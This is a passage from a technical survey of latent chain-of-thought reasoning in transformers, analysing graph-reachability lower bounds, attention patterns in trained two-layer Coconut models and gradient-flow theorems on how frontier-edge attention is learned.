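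This takes about one token per reachable node, so at most about $n$ steps instead of $n^2$. In the example, the model would write six nodes where the latent version has three thoughts. The latent version needs fewer steps because it adds a whole frontier at once, but the gap is much smaller than in the published comparison. The gap disappears when the graph is a single chain, because each frontier has only one node.

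### Lower bounds on written steps

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for models in which each head attends only to the position with the highest logit. In the worst case, such a model needs at least on the order of $|E| \log |V|$ written steps to solve reachability, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of nodes. A written breadth-first search achieves this bound. Because the paper's prompts spell out each node as a binary number, $|E| \log |V|$ is roughly the length of the prompt.

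The proof uses parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. If the written reasoning is much shorter than the input, one can fix some of the input bits so that the model's answer no longer depends on the rest. This is impossible for parity, because any bit left open can still change the answer. Amiri and colleagues then encode parity as a graph. A simple encoding uses two nodes for each point in the string, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A zero adds edges that keep the state, and a one adds edges that switch it. The last "odd" node is then reachable from the first "even" node exactly when the number of ones is odd.

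However, latent thoughts would hardly help on this graph. For $N$ bits the path is $N$ steps long, so Zhu and colleagues' model would also need about $N$ thoughts. Proving an advantage for latent thoughts requires graphs with a small diameter on which written reasoning must still be long.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove a similar bound in a different model, where only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of attended tokens can cross any cut in the input at each step. Reachability then requires on the order of $m$ written tokens for a graph with $m$ edges. They also give a method that takes $O(n^2)$ tokens, which matches the lower bound on dense graphs. Whether $O(m+n)$ tokens are always enough is open.

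Their experiments fit a linear rule, since the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used on reachability problems grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. The model solved problems with up to 101 nodes almost perfectly when it could reason, but its accuracy fell to chance when it couldn't. When they turned off its internal reasoning and asked for written reasoning of a set length, exactly 200 words were enough even for the largest graphs, but 50 or 100 were not.

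Neither bound gives a fair comparison with the latent construction, because the construction depends on attending to all matching edges at once, and both bounds rule this out. One applies to heads that can attend to only one position, and the other to models that can attend to only a fixed number of tokens per step. The short written search described above also attends to all matching edges at once, so it can take fewer than $m$ steps on a dense graph without contradicting either theorem.

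For ordinary soft attention, the known results depend on unproven conjectures. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two at equal numbers of steps. With about $\log n$ written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Most researchers expect reachability to lie outside this class. With about $\log n$ latent steps and wide enough vectors, a transformer can solve everything in the larger class $\mathsf{TC}^1$, which includes reachability. If the conjecture holds, a transformer can therefore solve reachability with about $\log n$ latent steps but not with about $\log n$ written steps. The result doesn't settle how many written steps between $\log n$ and $n$ are necessary.

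The latent model in this result also differs from Zhu and colleagues'. A search that adds one step per thought can't finish in $\log n$ thoughts if the path is longer than that. A vector with room for every pair of nodes can double the distance each time instead, by joining two known paths into a longer one, but this takes about $n^2$ entries. (Transformers can also get the necessary steps from extra layers, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves for depth that grows with $\log n$.)

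### What a latent step costs

A latent thought can replace many written tokens because it carries more information. A written token from the example's vocabulary of 13 carries less than four bits. A vector needs at least $n-1$ bits under any encoding, one for each node other than the root, to hold any possible set of reached nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes. The vectors therefore need more entries or more precise ones as the graphs grow.

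The construction uses far more space than this minimum. With three blocks of orthogonal embeddings, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would need more than 150,000 entries per vector, and the smallest GPT-2 has 768. Nearly orthogonal embeddings would save space but add some noise. If we choose them at random with $d$ entries, a thought holding $N$ nodes has an inner product of about $1/\sqrt N$ with each of them and typically about $1/\sqrt d$ with any other node. For 20 nodes and 768 entries, these are 0.22 and 0.04, which a threshold can separate. For several hundred nodes, it can't do so reliably. With such embeddings, the width must grow with the largest reached set, not with the whole vocabulary. Width also limited the trained model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*. It failed on questions that needed ten steps, and a wider version solved them.

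Precision is a smaller problem. The proof uses exact real numbers, but the smallest weights that matter are around $1/n$, or $1/n^2$ with the corrected threshold for dense graphs, so the number of digits only has to grow with $\log n$. Xu and Sato also allow this growth in their comparison.

They also show the trade-off for computations in general. Any computation that combines intermediate results has a size, the number of results, and a depth, the length of the longest chain in which each result depends on the one before. Written reasoning can produce one result per token, so its number of steps grows with the size, whereas latent reasoning can produce all results at the same depth together, so its number of steps grows with the depth. In their constructions, though, the latent model needs more parameters, by a factor of the computation's size.

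Xu and Sato compared latent and written steps on graphs with 32 nodes. Their latent model reached 95.8% accuracy after four iterations and 99.0% after six. Models that wrote out their steps reached 81.4% with 16 steps, 88.2% with 32 and 100% with 64. But the latent model was a looped transformer, which recomputes every position at each iteration, whereas a Coconut model adds one vector at a time. Xu and Sato chose the looped transformer because it was easier to train than Coconut, so their result is little evidence of whether Coconut models learn an efficient search.

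### Exploring in parallel and sampling

Other theoretical work finds that latent thoughts can hold several options at once. Xu and Sato credit this result for Coconut to both Zhu and colleagues and Gozeten and colleagues (2025). *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures how far a model's next-step distribution is from an even spread over all valid steps. It proves that written reasoning can move arbitrarily far from that even spread, while latent reasoning keeps a broad distribution. According to the paper, written reasoning is better at carrying out steps exactly. But an even spread over next steps is weak evidence of a search, as it was in the original Coconut study.

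*Let Me Think!* (2025) shows that on some graph connectivity problems, seeking the same breadth with a majority vote over many short written chains run in parallel is exponentially worse than using one long chain.

Written reasoning has its own advantage when the model samples its tokens, because it can make random choices along the way and use them to estimate quantities that are hard to compute exactly. One such quantity is the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula that requires at least one of several lists of conditions to hold. Random sampling gives good estimates efficiently, and no known deterministic method does as well. A latent chain is deterministic until the model produces an output token, so the same prompt always leads to the same thoughts. Xu and Sato prove that, if randomness does help with such counting problems, sampled written reasoning can approximate some distributions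 that latent reasoning can't, even with polynomially many steps.

This doesn't affect reachability, which has a single right answer that the model can find without random choices. It also doesn't apply to every method that reasons with vectors. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) samples three tokens at each step and merges them into one vector, so the chain is random again but still carries more than one candidate forward.

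## What do the attention patterns of trained two-layer models show?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training could produce quite different ones. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch and examined where they attend and what their latent thoughts contain. The trained models copy edges and follow them outward from the root much as the construction does. But they favour frontier nodes over other reached nodes, and within the frontier they favour the nodes that lead to the answer.

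### Training and accuracy

The models use the GPT-2 architecture with only two layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 entries. The 419 test problems take three or four steps, like the training problems.

Training proceeds in stages, as in the original Coconut method. At stage $i$, the model produces $i$ thoughts and then has to predict only the $i$-th node on the path to the answer, whereas Hao and colleagues had their model produce all the remaining written steps. In the example graph this path is S→B→D→G, so the target is B after one thought, D after two and G after three. Once the stage number exceeds the length of the path, the model produces one thought per step of the path, receives the answer marker and has to name the right candidate. Each stage lasts 25 epochs (passes through the training data), and training lasts 300 epochs in total.

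These models answered almost all the test problems correctly. Two-layer models without latent thoughts got about 75%, whether they wrote out their steps or answered straight away. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps got 83%. Guessing gives 50%, so a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 75%.

The models with written steps learned to write a single path rather than a breadth-first search, so this comparison is not between latent search and written search.

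Other runs gave similar accuracies. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the node labels in training and testing so that labels gave no information about a node's place in the graph. Their model got 96.2%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues independently trained the same kind of two-layer model and report 94.5% in one experiment and an average of 96.0% over three random seeds in another.

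The training settings matter a lot, though. In *Emergence of Superposition*, halving or doubling the learning rate cut accuracy to about 60%, and so did halving the width to 384. A 12-layer model got only 67.4%, but it got 99.6% after a longer first stage at a lower learning rate. Most of these failures probably reflect how hard the models are to train rather than a lack of embedding dimensions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a vocabulary of 40 tokens for this task, so the construction's three blocks of orthogonal embeddings would take 120 dimensions, plus some for the positions, which fits easily into a width of 384. The three blocks don't fit into a width of 64, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer model got 64.9% at that width.

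### What the first layer copies

The first layer seems to copy edges as it does in the construction. Zhu and colleagues show an attention map from a trained model in which the edge tokens put nearly all their attention on their own source and target. They call this single map representative, but it is not an average over the test set. The first layer of the four-layer model in *Emergence of Superposition* has the same pattern.

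The attention map shows which nodes an edge token reads, but not how it stores them. The token must mark which node is the source, or the second layer couldn't distinguish A→C from C→A. Trained models seem to have some equivalent of the construction's separate blocks, because their second layer gives little attention to edges whose source the search hasn't reached, even when it has reached their target.

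However, trained models don't have to assign operations exactly as the construction does. The construction uses five heads in the first layer, but a model with four heads per layer still got 98.0%. The readout also varied among trained models. In some, the answer marker got the two candidates from the reasoning marker, as in the construction. In others, it attended to the candidates directly in the first layer, or read them from the latent thoughts, which had copied them.

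### Where the second layer attends

To measure the search itself, Zhu and colleagues recorded how much attention each edge receives in the second layer while the model produces a thought. They compared reachable edges, whose source is in the reached set, with unreachable edges, whose source isn't. They also looked separately at the frontier edges, a subset of the reachable edges, and at the optimal edges, which are the frontier edges that lie on the way to the answer.

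The table gives the mean attention per edge in each group, with the standard deviation:

| Edge group | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.20 |
| Reachable | 2.12 ± 1.07 | 0.71 ± 0.92 | 0.38 ± 0.72 | 0.29 ± 0.66 |
| Frontier | 2.12 ± 1.07 | 1.00 ± 0.96 | 0.67 ± 0.87 | 0.61 ± 0.95 |
| Optimal | 2.54 ± 1.03 | 1.72 ± 1.13 | 1.67 ± 1.20 | 2.23 ± 1.35 |

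Step $i$ is the production of thought $i$, so the position that attends holds thought $i-1$. At step 1 this is the root, and the only reachable edges are the root's own. That is why the reachable and frontier figures are the same there. (The paper's text places the frontier sources $i$ steps from the root, but the identical figures only make sense if the distance is $i-1$.)

Many of these figures exceed one because Zhu and colleagues summed the attention scores over all eight heads and over the three tokens of an edge (source, target and edge token). Each head's scores add up to one across all positions, so the total over the eight heads is 8. The construction requires the attention to be on the edge token, but we can't confirm this from the table because the sums don't show how attention is divided among the three tokens.

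If all eight heads worked like the construction's single head, each of $k$ reachable edges would get a total attention of $8/k$. In the example graph, that is 4 for each of the two edges at step 1, 1.6 for each of the five at step 2, and 1.33 for each of the six at steps 3 and 4. The reachable mean should therefore fall as the search spreads, so the observed fall from 2.12 to 0.29 doesn't by itself mean that the thoughts match their edges less well.

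The construction also predicts that unreachable edges get almost no attention. This holds at first. A reachable edge gets about 50 times as much attention as an unreachable one at step 1, and 24 times as much at step 2. But the ratio drops to about 5 at step 3 and 2.4 at step 4.

Small scores on many edges also add up. An average test graph has 36 edges, and their attention scores can't total more than 8. The mean scores for step 4 fit within this limit only if at most about 21 of the edges are reachable. The other 15 would then get 0.12 each, or 1.8 together, which is about a fifth of all the attention. This is a rough estimate because the published means average over graphs of different sizes. In the worked example with $\tau = 30$, all the non-matching positions together got 0.3% at this step. The trained model's attention is much less selective, so later parts of the model have more to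 filter out.

The larger departure from the construction is among the reachable edges. In the construction, reachable, frontier and optimal edges all get the same attention, but in the trained models, mean attention rises from reachable to frontier to optimal edges from step 2 on. The reachable mean includes the frontier edges, and the frontier mean includes the optimal ones, so the differences are even larger than they look.

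Zhu and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but a plausible case shows the effect. Suppose that at step 2 there are three edges out of the root and five frontier edges, one of them optimal. The published means would then imply 1.72 for the optimal edge, 0.82 for each of the other four frontier edges, and 0.23 for each of the three old edges. In the construction, all eight edges would get 1.

If one frontier edge in five is also optimal at the later steps, the other four would average 0.42 at step 3 and 0.21 at step 4. The step 4 average isn't far above the 0.12 for unreachable edges, so much of the apparent preference for the frontier at that step would be a preference for the optimal edge.

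The standard deviations are large too. At step 2, the mean for reachable edges is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.92. Since scores can't be negative, many edges must get very little attention while a few get a lot. The means come from hundreds of graphs, so chance is unlikely to explain the order of the groups at later steps. But in any single graph, an optimal edge may well get less attention than some other frontier edge.

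At step 1, the advantage of the optimal edges is small enough to come from the averaging alone. If the means pool the edges of all graphs, a root with many edges counts more towards the reachable mean, while each graph counts about once towards the optimal mean. Suppose half the roots have two edges and half have five, and the model divides its attention equally among a root's edges. The reachable mean would then be 2.29 and the optimal mean 2.80, even with no preference for optimal edges. Averaging can't be the main explanation at step 4, where the optimal mean is almost eight times the reachable mean.

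### What the thoughts contain

Attention shows what a thought looks for. To see what it holds, Zhu and colleagues took the inner product of each thought with every node's embedding. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and these are the averages over the three runs:

| Node group | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
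| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The runs agree closely. They differ most on the optimal nodes in thought 3, where the results are 6.00, 5.44 and 6.43. The groups are nested as before, but now they describe the thought itself. The frontier of thought 1 is the root's neighbours, and its reachable nodes are those neighbours and the root. The embeddings in a trained model don't have length one, so the figures can be far above 1, and only their relative sizes matter here.

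As the construction predicts, reachable nodes stand out from unreachable ones in every thought. The mean for unreachable nodes stays around zero even at step 4, so on average the stray attention does not visibly add unreachable nodes to the thoughts. The construction also gives every reached node the same weight, but the trained models clearly do not.

The figures for thought 1 suggest that the model has already dropped the root. The published means imply that the root's inner product is about 0.5 if it has two neighbours and about −1.0 if it has three, compared with an average of 5.2 for the neighbours.

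A trained thought is therefore closer to the search frontier than to the full set of reached nodes. This is still enough for breadth-first search, because the search only needs to follow each node's outgoing edges once.

Training also gives the model little reason to keep old nodes, because the answer marker always comes after exactly as many thoughts as the path has steps, when the right candidate is on the frontier. A model that holds only the frontier might lose the answer if it had to produce extra thoughts, while the construction would not. Testing the trained model with extra thoughts would therefore show how much of the reached set it keeps.

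GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so in a model built this way, the inner product of a thought with a node's embedding is also the logit for that node as the next token. The table of inner products could therefore describe a set of nodes or only an uncertain prediction of the next one, the same weakness as in Hao and colleagues' original case study. The attention table gives some support to the first reading, because it shows the model following the edges out of several of these nodes at the next step. It doesn't show that the answer depends on those nodes, although removing the thoughts from models trained from scratch sharply reduces their accuracy.

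### Breadth-first search or a search that narrows?

The trained models have features of both breadth-first search and prioritised search, which ranks the branches and follows the promising ones first. The balance between the two changes from step to step.

If the inner products are treated as next-token logits, a node at the optimal mean would be about 4 times as probable as a node at the frontier mean after the first thought, 10 times after the second, 50 times after the third and 1,200 times after the fourth. The probability shifts from being spread over several plausible nodes to being almost all on one.

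Some of this narrowing needs no planning. All the problems take three or four steps, so the optimal node in thought 4 is always the answer, and in about half the problems the optimal node in thought 3 is too. The prompt names the answer as one of two candidates, so at the last step the model only has to find the candidate that is on the frontier. In the example, this would pick out G without any judgement about which branch looked promising.

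The models that copy the candidates into their thoughts would have the information needed to attend to edges that lead to a candidate. If they use it this way, they would also attend to edges into the wrong candidate. This might partly explain why unreachable edges get more attention at later steps, but the published averages don't separate edges into the wrong candidate from other unreachable edges.

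The preference in the first two thoughts is harder to explain by the candidates, because the answer is at least three steps away. A model could use simpler clues than the whole path, such as whether a neighbour of the root has any outgoing edges.

The node labels may have helped too. If they follow the order in which the ProsQA program adds nodes, a node's label is a clue to its depth. But when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the labels in the follow-up, most of the attention still fell on frontier edges, so the preference for the frontier doesn't depend on this clue. In the follow-up's four-layer model, the hidden states from the second layer onward also had larger inner products with reachable, frontier and optimal nodes.

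Hao and colleagues suggest another reason for the narrowing. In their fine-tuned GPT-2, the probabilities separated right nodes from wrong ones more clearly when a node was close to a dead end, where little remained to explore. They argue that latent thoughts have an advantage because they let the model delay its choice until the nodes are easier to evaluate. The growing preference in the two-layer models fits this idea, although the candidates would also produce the same pattern at the last step.

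The trained models don't seem to save less promising branches for later. An ordinary prioritised search keeps them in a queue and returns to them if its first choice fails. In these models, the weight on old nodes fades, so a branch with little weight may be lost unless the model can recover it from an earlier thought. This is closer to a breadth-first search that gradually drops branches. Unlike a strict breadth-first search, it can miss the answer if it gives the right branch too little weight early on. It is unknown whether this causes the few wrong answers.

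Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a similar mixture in their models. On test problems with four steps, they turned the hidden state at each reasoning position into probabilities for the nodes in the graph. The correct next node had the highest probability, but the wrong neighbours also had significant probability. Models that learned to write out their steps before learning to use latent thoughts showed a similar pattern, with slightly more probability on the correct node.

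They count this as superposition, which they define as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. The equal-weight sum in Lemma 2 is a much stronger requirement. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) nevertheless describes concurrent work as confirming that models trained from scratch on ProsQA carry out a parallel breadth-first search. The published patterns support a search that follows several branches at once, but not one that treats them equally.

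### Training on randomly chosen frontier nodes

The preference for optimal nodes may arise because the training target at every stage is the next node on the path to the answer. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained a variant called Coconut-BFS, which differs only in its training target. At stage $i$, the target is a node drawn at random from all those exactly $i$ steps from the root. In the example, the target after one thought is A or B with equal probability, and after two thoughts it is C or D.

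For these random targets, the best prediction is an even spread over the frontier, so training on them doesn't favor B over A. Yet the variant also reached near-perfect accuracy, and the inner products of its thoughts were distributed similarly to the original model's, including the extra weight on optimal nodes. The path targets therefore can't be the only source of that extra weight.

In both versions, the last part of training requires the model to output the right candidate, and the error signal passes back through all the thoughts. If more weight on the nodes that lead to the answer makes the answer easier to read out, this signal would favour thoughts with that extra weight, even when the earlier targets are random. Zhu and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but training a variant in which the final-answer loss can't change the thoughts would test this one.

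By contrast, the original model's targets before the final answer all lie on one correct path, but it still gives the other frontier nodes more weight than older nodes. So a model can learn to hold several branches even when its targets follow only one. This is less surprising if the model often can't tell which node comes next, since the best it can do then is spread its prediction across the possible nodes.

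In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that rewards the total probability on all frontier nodes, instead of drawing one frontier node as the target. This loss doesn't require an even spread, because a model that puts all the probability on one frontier node does just as well. The variant got 99.0% on the test set, compared with 96.2% for the version trained on the path.

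That difference is only 12 of the 419 problems, which isn't good evidence that the variant is better. The same paper reports 98.8% for the standard two-layer model in its comparison of settings, so two runs of the standard training differ by almost as much. The two variants do show that the model can learn the task without the correct path as its target at each step. The standard training and both variants all reward newly reached nodes over old ones, so an explanation of the frontier preference has to start there.

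## Why do frontier edges receive higher attention logits?

Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models held several branches at once, although nothing in the loss required them to explore more than one path. To explain this, they analysed training mathematically in a follow-up, showing how the second layer learns to follow edges out of the reached set and when this tendency stops growing. The analysis treats all those edges alike, so it doesn't explain why frontier edges get more attention than older ones. That preference probably comes from the training targets, which always lie one step beyond the nodes reached so far.

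### A second layer with one number to learn

Zhu and colleagues simplify the second layer so that a single number describes it. They assume the first layer has copied each edge's source and target onto its edge token. They omit the MLP and the division by length, and they use linear attention, so the logit itself serves as the score, without a softmax. Training changes only the matrix that compares thoughts with edges, which starts at zero.

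The matrix has a separate strength for each node, which sets how strongly a thought containing that node attends to edges that start there. Zhu and colleagues assume that node labels are randomly shuffled in the training data, and prove that all the strengths then stay equal throughout training. The layer therefore learns a single strength, the index-matching logit $\mu$.

Thought $c$ is again the equal-weight sum over the reached set $V_c$, so each node has the weight $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$. An edge that starts in the reached set gets the attention logit $\lambda\mu$, and every other edge gets zero. Let $d_v$ be the number of edges that lead from the reached set to node $v$. After attention, the layer's output for node $v$ is

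$$\xi_v = \lambda\,\big(\mathbf 1[v \in V_c] + \mu\, d_v\big)$$

where the first term carries over the nodes already in the thought and the second adds $\lambda\mu$ for every incoming edge. These numbers have two uses. They are the weights of the nodes in the next thought, and a softmax over them gives the probabilities with which the model predicts the next node.

### When μ stops growing

Zhu and colleagues compare two losses. The path loss, which Coconut uses, rewards the probability of the next node on the written solution's path. The breadth-first loss rewards the total probability of all nodes in $V_{c+1}$, however the model divides it among them.

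They follow $\mu$ under gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. For the path loss, with learning rate $\alpha$ and $n$ nodes in the graph, $\mu$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{|V_c|}}\,\big(d_\star - F(\mu)\big), \qquad F(\mu) = \frac{\sum_v d_v\, e^{\xi_v}}{\sum_v e^{\xi_v}}$$

Here $d_\star$ is the number of edges from the reached set to the demonstrated node, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of this number over the model's predictions. So $\mu$ grows as long as the demonstrated node has more of these edges than the model's predicted nodes have on average, and shrinks when it has fewer.

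Raising $\mu$ shifts probability towards nodes with many incoming edges, so $F(\mu)$ always increases with $\mu$. It approaches the largest in-degree of any node, $d_{\max}$, but never reaches it. (In-degree here counts only edges from the reached set.) This gives the two cases of Theorem 1 for the path loss:

- If $d_\star < d_{\max}$, there is exactly one value of $\mu$ at which $F(\mu) = d_\star$, and training converges to it.
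- If $d_\star = d_{\max}$, then $F(\mu)$ stays below $d_\star$ and $\mu$ grows without limit, at least as fast as a logarithm of the training time.

Under the breadth-first loss, $\mu$ always grows without limit because every increase in it moves probability from unreachable nodes to reachable ones, and the loss has no term that penalizes nodes with many incoming edges.

The example graph shows both cases at its second step, where thought 1 contains S, A and B, so $\lambda = 1/\sqrt3$. C has two incoming edges from these nodes, A, B and D have one each, and the other four nodes have none. The demonstrated path runs through D, so $d_\star = 1$ and $d_{\max} = 2$. Setting $F(\mu) = 1$ gives

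$$2e^{\lambda(1+\mu)} + 2e^{2\lambda\mu} + e^{\lambda\mu} = e^{\lambda} + 2e^{\lambda(1+\mu)} + e^{2\lambda\mu} + e^{\lambda\mu} + 3$$

The terms for A, B and D cancel, because their in-degree equals the average that the model has to match. What remains is

$$e^{2\lambda\mu} = 3 + e^{\lambda}$$

so $\mu$ settles at about 1.36. If the demonstrated node were C instead, $d_\star$ would be 2 and $\mu$ would grow forever.

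The predicted probabilities show why a larger $\mu$ would hurt when D is the target:

| μ | S | A and B (each) | C | D | G, X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 29.0% |
| 1.36 | 9.1% | 19.9% | 24.5% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7.8% | 78.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 98.6% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

From 0 to 1.36, D gains probability because the unreachable nodes lose it. Above 1.36, D loses probability to C faster than it gains it from the other nodes. The breadth-first loss falls with every row of the table because it depends only on the last column.

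Zhu and colleagues interpret the finite value of $\mu$ as a balance between exploration and exploitation. The model doesn't use the edges when $\mu$ is zero. If $\mu$ is very large, it selects the node with the most incoming edges, but that count is a local property and isn't evidence that the node leads to the answer.

In this example, though, the balance is a poor predictor. The layer gives D at most 11.2%, less than the 12.5% from a random guess among eight nodes. The old nodes A and B have the same in-degree as D and also keep their carried-over weight, so using the same strength for all edges can't put D ahead of them.

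Theorem 1 covers one graph, one path and one step, with all possible relabellings. A real training set mixes many cases. If they share one $\mu$, their pulls on it add up in the same equation, and $\mu$ settles at a finite value when the demonstrated node in at least one case has fewer incoming edges than some other node. If half the solutions for the example graph went through C and half through D, $\mu$ would settle at about 3.3. The model would then give C 56% and D only 8%, although both are right equally often.

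### What in-degree does to the thoughts

Theorem 2 describes how the simplified layer turns any thought into the next one, on any graph. If thought $c$ contains each node $u$ of the reached set with some positive weight $\lambda_u$, the weight of node $v$ in thought $c+1$ is

$$\beta_v = \lambda_v\,\mathbf 1[v \in V_c] \;+\; \mu \sum_{u \in V_c,\; u \to v} \lambda_u$$

For any positive $\mu$, every node in $V_{c+1}$ gets a positive weight and every other node gets zero. The search therefore never misses a reachable node, on graphs from the training set or on new ones. But the weights become uneven, because this layer lacks the MLP that resets them in the constructed transformer.

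Starting from S with weight 1, thought 1 contains S with weight 1 and A and B with weight $\mu$ each. In thought 2, C has $2\mu^2$ and D has $\mu^2$. By thought 3, the total weight is divided like this:

| Node | Share at μ = 1.36 | Share at μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| A and B (each) | 14.4% | 1.5% |
| C | 39.2% | 30.6% |
| D | 19.6% | 15.3% |
| G | 8.9% | 51.0% |

C has twice the weight of D in both columns because two paths lead to C and one leads to D. Among nodes that the search has just reached, a node's weight is proportional to the number of shortest paths to it from the root, whatever the value of $\mu$. If the paths split in two and merge again ten times in a row, the last node has 1,024 times the weight of a node at the same distance with only one path.

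This weakens the argument that a bounded $\mu$ keeps several branches open. In the linear layer, a larger $\mu$ makes the predicted probabilities concentrate on C, but the thought still contains D with half of C's weight. The thought would concentrate on C only if something exponentiated the weights before the next step, as softmax attention does.

The table also shows a bias toward new nodes. Each pass multiplies the weight of newly reached nodes by $\mu$, while older nodes mostly keep the weight they had. At thought 1, the edges out of A and B get $\mu$ times the logit of the edges out of S, so frontier edges have higher logits whenever $\mu$ is above 1. Theorem 1 doesn't capture this effect because it assumes equal weights. The effect depends on linear attention, however. Softmax scores can't add up to more than one, so a larger $\mu$ would not amplify new nodes this way unless the value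 matrix did.

### Why the targets favour the frontier

In experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that most of the attention went to frontier edges rather than to all edges out of the reached set. They attribute this to the path loss, which in practice encourages the model to predict the current frontier instead of nodes it has already explored.

A small extension of their equation supports this. Suppose the layer had two strengths, $\mu_{\text{new}}$ for edges that start on the frontier and $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for edges that start at older nodes. An older node is at most $c-1$ steps from the root, so its edges lead to nodes at most $c$ steps away. The demonstrated node lies on a shortest path and is exactly $c+1$ steps away, so no older edge can lead to it.

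The demonstrated node's in-degree from older nodes is therefore always zero, while the average of this in-degree over the model's predictions is positive whenever older edges exist. So the path loss always pushes $\mu_{\text{old}}$ down. In the example, S→A and S→B only add probability to A and B, which are never the right prediction at this step. As $\mu_{\text{old}}$ falls, $\mu_{\text{new}}$ settles at the same 1.36 as before, but the probability of D approaches 18.6% instead of 11.2%.

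To use two attention strengths, the model has to tell old source nodes from new ones, which it can't do from a thought that weights all its nodes equally. But a single strength $\mu$ is enough if the thought contains less of the old nodes. For example, if the thought has dropped S, the edges S→A and S→B get low logits. The path loss encourages such thoughts because the model feeds back the same vector it uses to predict the next node. The trained models' thoughts do contain much more of the frontier than of older nodes.

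This explanation also covers the variants trained without the correct path, since their targets are never older nodes either. If the explanation is right, training with a loss that rewards old and new nodes equally should shrink or remove the frontier preference, which would make it a good test. Zhu and colleagues' breadth-first loss is close to this in theory, but a model could satisfy it by always predicting the root and never a new node, so for the experiments they replaced it with a version that rewards only the frontier.

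### The measured logit gap

To see how well the theory describes real training, Zhu and colleagues tracked the second layer's attention logits in a complete two-layer model with softmax attention and MLPs. This was the model with shuffled node labels that reached 96.2% on the test set. They trained it for 350 epochs, with 150 in the first stage and 25 in each later stage. At every stage, they mixed in data from earlier stages with probability 0.1 to prevent forgetting.

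Zhu and colleagues could not measure $\mu$ directly, because the theory assumes that edges from outside the reached set have a logit of zero, and in the trained model they don't. They instead used the difference between the logits on frontier edges and those on all other edges, measured on the test set.

In the first stage, this gap rose steadily for thought 1 and levelled off near 60 after about 125 epochs. In the second stage, the model needed far fewer epochs to develop a positive gap for thought 2. Gaps also appeared for thoughts 3 and 4, although the model had not yet trained with more than two thoughts.

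The quick transfer makes sense because the same two layers produce every thought. Once they can match a node in the input with the edges that start there, they can do the same at the next step if the thought resembles a sum of node embeddings. GPT-2 makes this resemblance easy to achieve by using the same matrix to read and predict tokens, but a version with two separate matrices reached the same 98.8% accuracy in the follow-up's comparison.

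With the frontier version of the breadth-first loss, the gap for thought 1 grew much faster and showed no sign of levelling off after 150 epochs. The two losses gave more similar gaps for thoughts 3 and 4. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mixing stages and passing error signals back through earlier thoughts reduces this difference.

The gap is a clean measure of the theory's $\mu$ only at thought 1, when the root is the only reached node and its edges are the only reachable ones. From thought 2 on, the non-frontier edges include edges out of older reached nodes as well as unreachable edges, and $\mu$ concerns only the unreachable ones. A rising gap could then mean that the model is getting better at ignoring either kind.

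### Learning to answer

After the thought stages, the model learns to turn the last thought into an answer. Zhu and colleagues analyse this separately, with the thoughts held fixed and two numbers to learn. The carryover strength $\mu_A$ sets how much of the last thought reaches the output, and the candidate lift $\mu_R$ adds the same amount to both candidates. If $\lambda_v$ is the weight of node $v$ in the last thought (zero for unreached nodes), its output is

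$$\xi_v = \mu_A \lambda_v + \mu_R\,\mathbf 1[v \text{ is a candidate}]$$

The right candidate beats the wrong one by $\mu_A$ times its weight in the thought, however large $\mu_R$ is. The lift from $\mu_R$ is necessary because other reached nodes may have more weight than the right candidate. If we scale thought 3 at $\mu = 1.36$ to length one, the right candidate, G, has a weight of 0.18 and C has 0.80. Unless $\mu_R$ is more than 0.62 times $\mu_A$, the model will answer C, which isn't a candidate.

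By Theorem 3, gradient flow finds a suitable ratio. Both strengths grow without limit, and $\mu_R/\mu_A$ approaches the smallest weight of any right candidate in the training set plus the largest amount by which another node outweighs the right candidate. If the example were the only training case, the ratio would be 0.80, and G would beat both Y and C by the same margin. Even with uneven thoughts, the probability of the right answer also approaches one on new graphs, as long as other nodes don't outweigh the right candidate by more than they did in training.

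In the trained model, Zhu and colleagues measured the answer marker's logit for the last thought in the first layer and its logit for the reasoning marker in the second. Both rose quickly once the answer stage began and levelled off after about five epochs. Test accuracy jumped from near chance to its final level in the same stage. (The second measurement makes sense only for models that read the candidates from the reasoning marker, and some trained models use other routes.)

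The two logits grew together, as the theorem predicts, but not without limit. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the thoughts keep changing during this stage, whereas the theory holds them fixed.

### Does the plateau confirm Theorem 1?

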